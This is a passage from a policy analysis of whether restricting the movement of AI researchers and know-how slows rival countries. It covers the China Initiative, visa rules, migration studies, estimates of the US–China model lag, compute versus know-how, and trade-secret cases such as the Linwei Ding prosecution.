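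The government's best cases involved companies. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Another jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, of stealing secret formulas for can linings that had cost nearly $120 million to develop. She received 14 years. These cases show that Chinese organisations did recruit insiders, and that prosecutors could deal with them under ordinary criminal law without treating undisclosed research ties as a warning sign of espionage.

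The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. He said the department would keep pursuing Chinese espionage and apply a stricter standard to academic cases.

Defenders of the initiative argue that convictions are the wrong measure of its success, because most economic espionage goes undetected and publicity about a few cases makes employees and universities more careful. The evidence partly supports them, since American universities did tighten their disclosure rules and scientists withdrew from Chinese recruitment programmes. But deterrence also affected innocent researchers. The National Institutes of Health ran a parallel campaign, asking universities about roughly 250 scientists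 with suspected undisclosed foreign ties. According to the journal *Science*, 103 of them lost their jobs, and in most of these cases no court tested the accusation.

### Visa bans by institution

In May 2020, President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to any organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Under that strategy, civilian and military users share technology. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months, and consular officers cited the proclamation in nearly 2,000 refusals in fiscal 2021. CSET had predicted that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

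The rule uses a person's university as a sign of what they may do later. The government has not published a list of the institutions the rule covers, so applicants don't learn that theirs is covered until an officer refuses them. The rule costs little to run and probably excludes some people who would have gone on to military work. But it also excludes their classmates who wanted to emigrate, and anyone turned away may end up in a Chinese laboratory instead of an American one. Because people refused at the border have no later career in the United States to study, the rule's benefits are as hard to observe as those of deemed export licences.

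President Biden kept the proclamation in force. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, but three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas, initially for a year. Officials later clarified that the fee did not apply to people changing status inside the country, which spared most graduates of American universities. From February 2026 a new rule weighted the visa lottery towards higher-paid jobs, which should favour AI researchers. Both H-1B measures aimed to protect American workers' jobs and wages, so any effect on the flow of know-how is incidental.

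The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank that tracks research output and ranks China ahead in many critical technologies, has argued for going further. In 2023 it called for "export controls on talent", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democracies Should Consider New Export Controls on Tech 'Talent,' Researchers Say*. Democracies would place narrow limits on the movement of some of their own experts, for example to stop them leading defence technology programmes in Russia, China or Iran. A government would first have to identify a serious security risk, then keep the limits as mild as possible. The institute also wanted stricter, repeated visa checks on people with links to foreign defence laboratories, and free movement for researchers among friendly countries. This is more careful than a ban by nationality, but it depends on officials being able to tell in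 advance which few experts matter.

### What happened to the research

Several studies have tried to measure the effect of these policies on science. The broadest, *Building a Wall Around Science* by the economist Robert Flynn and colleagues (2024), examined careers and publications in both countries. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, and those who did were 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6 per cent less productive as anti-Chinese feeling grew.

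Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists cited American research much less than before, but that their average productivity did not fall. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, reports that after the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published less influential papers than colleagues who had worked with people elsewhere. The loss was greater among the most productive researchers. The two findings are compatible, since only a minority of Chinese scientists had American co-authors and a loss among them could easily have little effect on the average. Together they suggest that breaking off contact slowed some of China's best-connected scientists without slowing Chinese science as a whole.

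A third study, by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, found that during the National Institutes of Health investigations, American life scientists with earlier collaborators in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries. The break in contact also hurt the leading country, much as both camps lost from the break after 1914.

All these studies compare groups over a few years that included a trade war and a pandemic. China closed its borders to most travel from March 2020 because of the pandemic, and that alone would have reduced visits and joint work. Flynn and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their main data on students end in 2019, but the China Initiative was only a year old then. Their estimates therefore reflect the general worsening of relations more than any single policy.

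The evidence on departures has a similar weakness. *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, used addresses on published papers to trace scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and then left. Their number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent, or from about 430 people to about 1,760. Part of the rise reflects a larger population of Chinese scientists in America and better jobs in China, although departures grew faster after 2018.

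Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of whom 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. People who were already worried were probably more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving may not go. More worryingly, 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. These scientists stayed in the country but did less of the research that the government wanted to fund.

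Scientists who go home can be very useful there. In 2023 Dongbo Shi and colleagues compared young researchers who returned under China's Young Thousand Talents programme with similar researchers who stayed abroad. The programme attracted good scientists but seldom the very best. Once home, the returnees published more papers as team leaders than those who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger teams. China still recruits this way. Just Security mentions a programme called Qiming and efforts to attract top researchers with no previous ties to China.

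The most damaging departure on record was an earlier one, that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist sympathies. The government held him under partial house arrest for five years, so that his knowledge would be out of date, then let him leave for China in 1955, where he went on to lead the missile programme. The delay had little effect on what he could teach and organise, because his value lay more in general skill than in particular secrets.

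### Where AI researchers trained and where they work

A control that drives people away would affect AI more than most fields. The usual source on where AI researchers come from is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, the former China research group of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It samples researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and treats them as roughly the top 20 per cent of the field. It counts the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The first edition used the 2019 conference and the second used the 2022 conference.

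| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| First degree in China, among those working in the United States | 27% | 38% |

The last row covers only researchers at American institutions, though later accounts sometimes apply the 38 per cent to the whole field. Multiplying it by the share of top researchers working in the United States gives an estimate of the share of all top researchers who were Chinese-trained and worked there. This was 16 per cent in both 2019 (0.59 × 0.27) and 2022 (0.42 × 0.38), while almost all of the growth in Chinese-trained researchers took place elsewhere, mostly in China. About a third of Chinese-trained researchers worked in the United States in 2022, down from more than half in 2019.

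This limits what visa policy can achieve now. Restricting Chinese researchers in America would affect a shrinking share of China's talent but still remove a large share of America's. The American share was higher among the very best researchers. Of roughly the top 2 per cent, 57 per cent worked in the United States in 2022 and 12 per cent in China. Conference papers are an imperfect guide because the leading American companies publish less than they did and many of their best engineers never appear in the sample.

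Most Chinese researchers who reach the United States stay. CSET found that about 90 per cent of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in 2017. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 top Chinese AI researchers from MacroPolo's first sample who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American universities or companies. The United States therefore lost about 2 per cent of this group a year, over a period that included the China Initiative, a pandemic and Beijing's recruitment drives. That is less than talk of an exodus suggests, but a few departures can still matter if the people who leave know how to run a large project.

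A ban on foreign staff at American AI companies would have a much larger effect. According to MacroPolo, about 62 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions took their first degree abroad; CSET's estimate is 70 per cent. A ban would remove a smaller share, since many of these people have become citizens or permanent residents and would not count as foreign persons. It would mainly affect younger researchers, who are still waiting for green cards. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, it named 11 leading recruits. All of them were immigrants who had studied abroad, and seven were born in China.

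Screening people for their contacts would cost much less. Just Security points out that American arms regulations already allow this in some cases. Nationality alone does not bar certain foreign employees from technical data if their employer has checked them for regular travel to particular countries, continuing dealings with those countries' agents, or business ties there. But China puts pressure on people through relatives who may have no dealings with its government, and a questionnaire will not reveal this pressure.

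### The people who built DeepSeek

In April 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution tested whether Chinese developers depend on staff trained in America. If they did, closing American laboratories to Chinese researchers would at least slow the next generation. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people credited on five DeepSeek papers and found usable records for 201. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Only 49, about 24 per cent, had ever had an American affiliation, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States. Fifteen were based there at the time of the study.

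An American ban on Chinese researchers would therefore have had no direct effect on at least three-quarters of the team that built DeepSeek's models. It might still have affected them indirectly, because a year in the right laboratory can be enough to learn a way of working and teach it to colleagues at home. The British laser builders did this after much shorter visits. Author lists don't show who taught whom, but nothing in the records suggests that the 49 played a special part, and the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he prefers young graduates of Chinese universities.

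DeepSeek is not typical of all Chinese developers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead its basic AI research in 2025. Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. ByteDance and Tencent made these hires from abroad for senior roles, where experience of large projects is most valuable. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing has trained many others in the Chinese industry since 1998, and they did not need American visas to work there.

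The evidence suggests that restricting junior foreign staff in America would do little to slow established Chinese developers, which can train their own. Restricting the departure of a few senior people might delay a particular company for longer, but it would be much harder to justify. Many of them are free to leave and have broken no law, and even if a court protected specific secrets, it could not stop them from using their general skills.

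### Moves between American companies

A Chinese developer that wants to hire an experienced engineer can recruit from several American companies, and know-how passes between those companies all the time. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival for a set period. In 2024 it extended this to agreements signed in other states. An engineer can move from OpenAI to Anthropic without a waiting period, as long as they take no files and reveal no trade secrets.

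Many AI researchers and engineers move between rival companies. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and about eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for its new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was competing for the same people and may have exaggerated, but offers anywhere near that size imply that an employer expects one person to bring something it can't easily get from papers.

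*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of AI workers changing employers. It uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to trace moves within the United States, within Europe and within Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. The study identified AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions, so it covers data scientists at Walmart as well as researchers at Google.

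Hiring became more concentrated. The tenth of firms that hired the most AI workers took 56 per cent of them in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. Firms that had hired many in the past also attracted more than a proportional share of new ones. In the United States, Li and colleagues put the strength of this effect at an exponent of 1.046:

new AI hires ∝ (past AI hires)^1.046

A firm with ten times as many past hires as another would attract about 11 times as many new hires. For other workers the exponent was 0.965, which gives about 9 times as many.

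Membership of the leading group changed often, though. The study scored each firm by how well connected it was, giving more credit for workers who came from well-connected firms, and called the top tenth the core. In an average year, 27 per cent of the American firms in the AI core dropped out, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the network of other workers. Better-connected firms were also worth more a year later, by about 2 per cent for a typical difference in score, after allowing for the number of AI workers they employed.

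Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms benefit from where their recruits have worked, as well as from the number of recruits. That fits what is known about tacit knowledge, but a firm with good prospects would also attract well-connected staff and rise in value, and the data can't fully separate the two explanations. The data also don't cover moves between the United States and China, or anything after 2022, when competition for language-model researchers became much more intense. They do show that even before then, no company kept its AI staff to itself for long.

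Laws on non-compete clauses offer a test of what happens when a government makes it harder to change employers. In 1985 Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on the clauses while reforming another law. Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors in Michigan then changed employers about 8 per cent less often than inventors in comparable states, with the largest drop among narrow specialists. A later study by Marx found that the state also lost inventors, especially its more productive ones, to places that did not enforce the clauses. Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2023) compared many such changes in state law and estimated that a typical increase in enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the following ten years.

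These results are probably the best guide to what would be lost by slowing movement among AI developers, because they come from peacetime, private firms and workers who had somewhere else to go. They also measure everything a state lost by holding people in place, including companies that were never founded. However, patents are a rough measure of AI research, and a rule that only stopped people from joining foreign rivals would affect far fewer moves than one that covered every competitor.

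Some AI companies use non-compete clauses where the law allows. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. A year's pay is a modest price if a researcher's knowledge loses most of its value in that time. An employer can also impose this delay without checking anyone's nationality, but it keeps a skilled person idle and doesn't restrict colleagues in California who know the same things.

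## How far behind followers are, and how much of the gap is know-how

Career records show who moved, but not what their new employers can build. Tests of finished models are better evidence of that. Analysts take the best Chinese model at a given time and count the months since the best American model was at the same level. Their estimates for 2026 range from just over one month to nine months. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from know-how and how much from chips, money or management.

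### From test scores to months

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. To measure China's lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and counts the time since the last day the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

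Newer scores from Epoch AI show how much this measure fluctuates. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the same method puts the lag at 7.1 months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and the lag dropped to 4.4 months. By 1 September no Chinese model in the data had beaten K3, and the lag had grown to 5.9 months. A lag measured on the day a follower releases a new best model therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

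Small differences in score can also change the measured lag. Kimi K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, an American model from March. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, the two would have counted as equals under Epoch's rule, and the lag on release day would have fallen to 2.8 months. But the 90 per cent margin of error on K3's score is about five points wide.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. This estimate uses a more generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The generous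 rule probably explains much of why open models appear closer to the frontier than Chinese ones, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open.

The US government tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that success depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty:

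P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates these abilities from the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time.

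*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. They took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023 to July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis considers the first reliable agent. DeepSeek-R1 equalled o1 in mathematics after four months, but the figure for o1 is longer because R1 still trailed on the wider set of tests that SemiAnalysis used.

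Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time followers take to catch up halves with each generation. They base this on three cases, and if the agent era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time for that era is six months. Leaders also kept advancing in the meantime, and Anthropic had just released Opus 4.7 when Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April 2026.

### Why the estimates disagree

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". For this, it relied heavily on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers, which can hide large differences in ability. As Epoch AI points out, voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though such small models do much worse on some tests.

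Percentages can mislead in a similar way. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. A small percentage and a long lag can both be right, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. In CAISI's run of a hard science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, which means DeepSeek's model made more than twice as many mistakes.

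Developers can also tune a model to public tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models that were two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on a public programming test and by 34 on one CAISI keeps private. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls, so its finding that V4 Pro lags is convenient for the department. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch's index also places V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index and was about five months behind.

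The measured gap also depends on the subject tested. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards coding and everyday agent work, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The gap was wider in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

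All these lags are measured between release dates, and developers often have a model long before the public does. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not release a comparable model, Fable 5, for general use until 9 June. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Chinese developers also delay release, so only the difference between the delays distorts the measured lag. If American companies wait three months and Chinese ones wait one, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one.

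Most of these measures describe past gaps. scaling01 also projected that the Chinese trend would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The forecast assumes that trends continue in a straight line, but it comes closer to telling a government what it wants to know, which is how long a new capability will remain out of a rival's reach.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
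|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023–25 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, private and public tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek, cited by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, coding and agent index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |
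| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models and the first reliable agents | 4.8–6 |

Four to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate of how far followers lag in general ability in mid-2026. The lower estimates come from tests that developers chose or could prepare for.

### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate computing power from know-how. The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

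log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The period term captures methods that the whole field shares, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to one model. The researchers convert a term to a multiple of compute with the formula 10^(term ÷ 0.79). DeepSeek's developer term of 0.28, for example, means it got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would from 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's multiple was about 60.

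| Source of the differences between models | Share |
|---|---:|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Methods the field shares | 7% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Individual model | 47% |

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best late one, GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Compute explained 77 per cent of the first model's performance and 88 per cent of the second's. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. If so, controls on know-how can affect only a small part of the lag.

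But the 80 to 90 per cent reflects enormous growth in compute over two years, not the gap between rivals at one moment. The difference in compute between American and Chinese developers is perhaps tenfold. In the study's equation, a tenfold difference is worth 0.79, and OpenAI's developer term is 0.52 higher than DeepSeek's. Compute would then explain about 60 per cent of the gap between two such companies, and know-how 40 per cent. The 40 per cent is very uncertain, because the margin of error on OpenAI's term is so wide that the term may be zero.

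The compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model. If the true number were a tenth of the study's estimate, the contribution of compute to the improvement since Llama 2 would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 on the log-odds scale, and GPT-4.5's own design would account for more of it.

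Results were similar on a mathematics test, but the sample also has gaps. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which used the most important new method of the period. When the researchers added ten of them, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier. Only 122 of the 809 models came from major developers, and hundreds of the others were variants of the same base models, so the data contain far less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would.

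A more basic problem is that the study can count know-how as compute. A team that can keep tens of thousands of chips working together can train a larger model, and the study's equation attributes the result to the model's size. But keeping that many chips working together is the team skill newcomers find hardest to copy. A company with better methods also attracts more money and buys more chips. The study therefore probably understates what know-how contributes at the frontier, though nobody can say by how much.

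Differences within companies were also large. After allowing for developer, period and compute, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialised models and experiments that went badly. Still, if a company had one powerful secret recipe, its models should be more uniform than this. An engineer who leaves may know what made one model succeed without being able to repeat that success on the next.

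Know-how had a clearer effect below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period, and shared methods and company secrets contributed about equally to the drop. Controls on know-how might therefore do more to stop a weak follower from building a useful model with little compute than to hold back China's leading companies.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

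In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considered whether better methods could make up for a gap of that size. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged, so the follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader.

A follower could overtake the leader only by out-inventing it. Having few chips may help, since it gives a company more reason to gamble on methods that save compute. But testing new methods also takes compute, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, help more at larger scale. The leaders also pay junior researchers roughly twice what DeepSeek does. Epoch thinks that, if anything, innovation favours the side with more chips.

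Copying the leader's methods helps more, as rivals showed by quickly matching o1, but the leader can copy too. Economists have estimated that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 or 3 per cent. That benefit is real, but it would hardly make up for a company losing nine-tenths of its chips.

Distillation is the most promising of the three, because a leader has little to gain from training on a weaker model's answers. Epoch guesses, on patchy evidence, that it can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several. One open model that used distillation outperformed its peers with a sixth of the training data, but other improvements contributed to that result. The reduction is smaller when the copy has to do well across many subjects, and much smaller models lose a good deal of ability. Epoch concludes that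 followers probably can't close the whole tenfold gap.

A shortage of chips is therefore a serious rival explanation for the lag. American controls and weak domestic production keep chips scarce in China. Epoch's tentative view is that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too. It thought that new American data centres could widen the compute gap in the near term, although Chinese companies might get more chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. It considered the gap between American and Chinese AI unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that this gap may be widening.

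A rough calculation suggests that having fewer chips could explain most of the lag. Suppose the leader's compute and methods each improve fourfold a year, for a combined sixteenfold. The figure for methods is Amodei's, and the one for compute is an assumption. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would then be ten months behind. The measured lag is shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference. If distillation shrinks the effective compute gap to threefold, chips account for nearly five months of a seven-month lag, leaving about two for other know-how, money and management.

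### American companies that also lag

Chips can't be the whole story, because some companies with plenty of them are also behind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI can buy any chip on the market and hire directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Applying Epoch's US–China method to individual models gives these lags on release day:

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---:|
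| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 16 July | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba, China | 2 August | 4.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta, US | 5 August | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI, US | 12 August | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek, China | 13 August | 6.2 |

The American followers were about as far behind as the Chinese ones, so a lag of five or six months can evidently arise without government controls on chips or know-how. Ordinary company secrecy, the time it takes to build a good team, or poor decisions may be responsible. The comparison covers only a few weeks, the scores have wide margins of error, and Chinese models may do worse on private tests. But it is still a reason to be cautious about attributing the Chinese lag to export controls.

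It also suggests that know-how in the broad sense matters a good deal, since Meta and xAI had money and chips but still lacked something. It is less clear whether a government could keep that know-how from a rival. If it is the judgement of a team that has worked together for years, it would stay with the team even without controls.

### What a three-month delay would look like

Suppose the lag is seven months and a control on know-how is already in force. These two accounts, with invented numbers, fit that measurement equally well:

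| Months of lag | Control does nothing | Control works |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips and money | 5 | 2 |
| Know-how, without the control | 2 | 2 |
| Added by the control | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Removing the control would change nothing in the first account, but in the second it would cut the lag to four months. A third possibility is that the control delays the rival by three months but slows the leader enough to cancel the gain. A steady lag is compatible with all three. Leaks make them even harder to tell apart, because a rival that steals a method but lacks the chips to use it may be as far behind as one that has the chips but not the method.

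Suppose a new government control lengthens the lag from seven months to ten. At the frontier's recent pace, those three months are about 3.5 points on Epoch's index, less than the margin of error on Kimi K3's score. K3's release alone moved the lag by nearly three months in a day, without any change of policy. Analysts would need to watch many releases to distinguish the control's effect from ordinary variation.

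A rival with spare chips could also make up the three months by using 30 to 40 per cent more training compute, at the rates of progress that RAND and Amodei gave. A rival that can't get more chips would have to accept the delay. A control on know-how is therefore more effective when chips are scarce, and part of its apparent success would be due to the chip controls. To separate the two effects, analysts would need a period in which a government changed one control and left the other alone. The US rule of October 2022 doesn't allow this comparison because it restricted chips, machines and people together.

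## Theft, distillation and released weights

A follower can also close part of the gap without hiring the leader's staff or reading its papers. Employees sometimes take files with them when they leave. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and customers can train a new model on an existing model's answers. Some developers publish their weights, and some companies sell training data to any buyer. Most public information about theft and distillation comes from the companies that say they were the victims.

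### The Google engineer

The best-documented insider case involves the machines that train models, not a model itself. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes how he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded one of his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

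Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, as Tucker reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). A second indictment raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him of all 14 in January 2026. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

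Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up programme that had funded it, and three related firms. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as replying that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets.

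None of these accounts mentions a working machine built from the files. That is unsurprising, because Ding had documents but no team like Google's and no way to make Google's chips. The software for running thousands of chips together may have been the most useful part, since newcomers struggle to learn how to do this.

A ban on Chinese staff would have kept Ding out of Google. A licence requirement probably wouldn't have, because officials rarely refuse licences and nothing in the public record suggests that he looked suspicious when Google hired him. He began copying files three years later, while a Chinese company was trying to recruit him, and kept uploading them to an account on Google's own cloud service for about a year. Checks on employees' outside jobs or an alarm for unusual copying would have had a better chance of catching him.

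### Suits between American companies

Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say trade secret suits have become popular among AI companies because engineers are in such demand and other legal protection is scarce. Elon Musk's xAI sued one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. In the complaint, summarised in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that Li took secrets about its Grok chatbot to bring to OpenAI, sold about $7 million of shares and quit three days later. It also alleges that he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing, and the suit was still open in June 2026.

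xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, this time without leave to try again. xAI had relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin held that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that penalising it would expose any employer who did so, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

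A larger dispute between Apple and OpenAI concerns consumer devices rather than frontier models. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, accusing them of using its secrets to develop hardware. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, alleging that an engineer who joined from Apple learned OpenAI's device plans in six months and took documents back to Apple, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Each company denies the other's accusations. Apple says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using its confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

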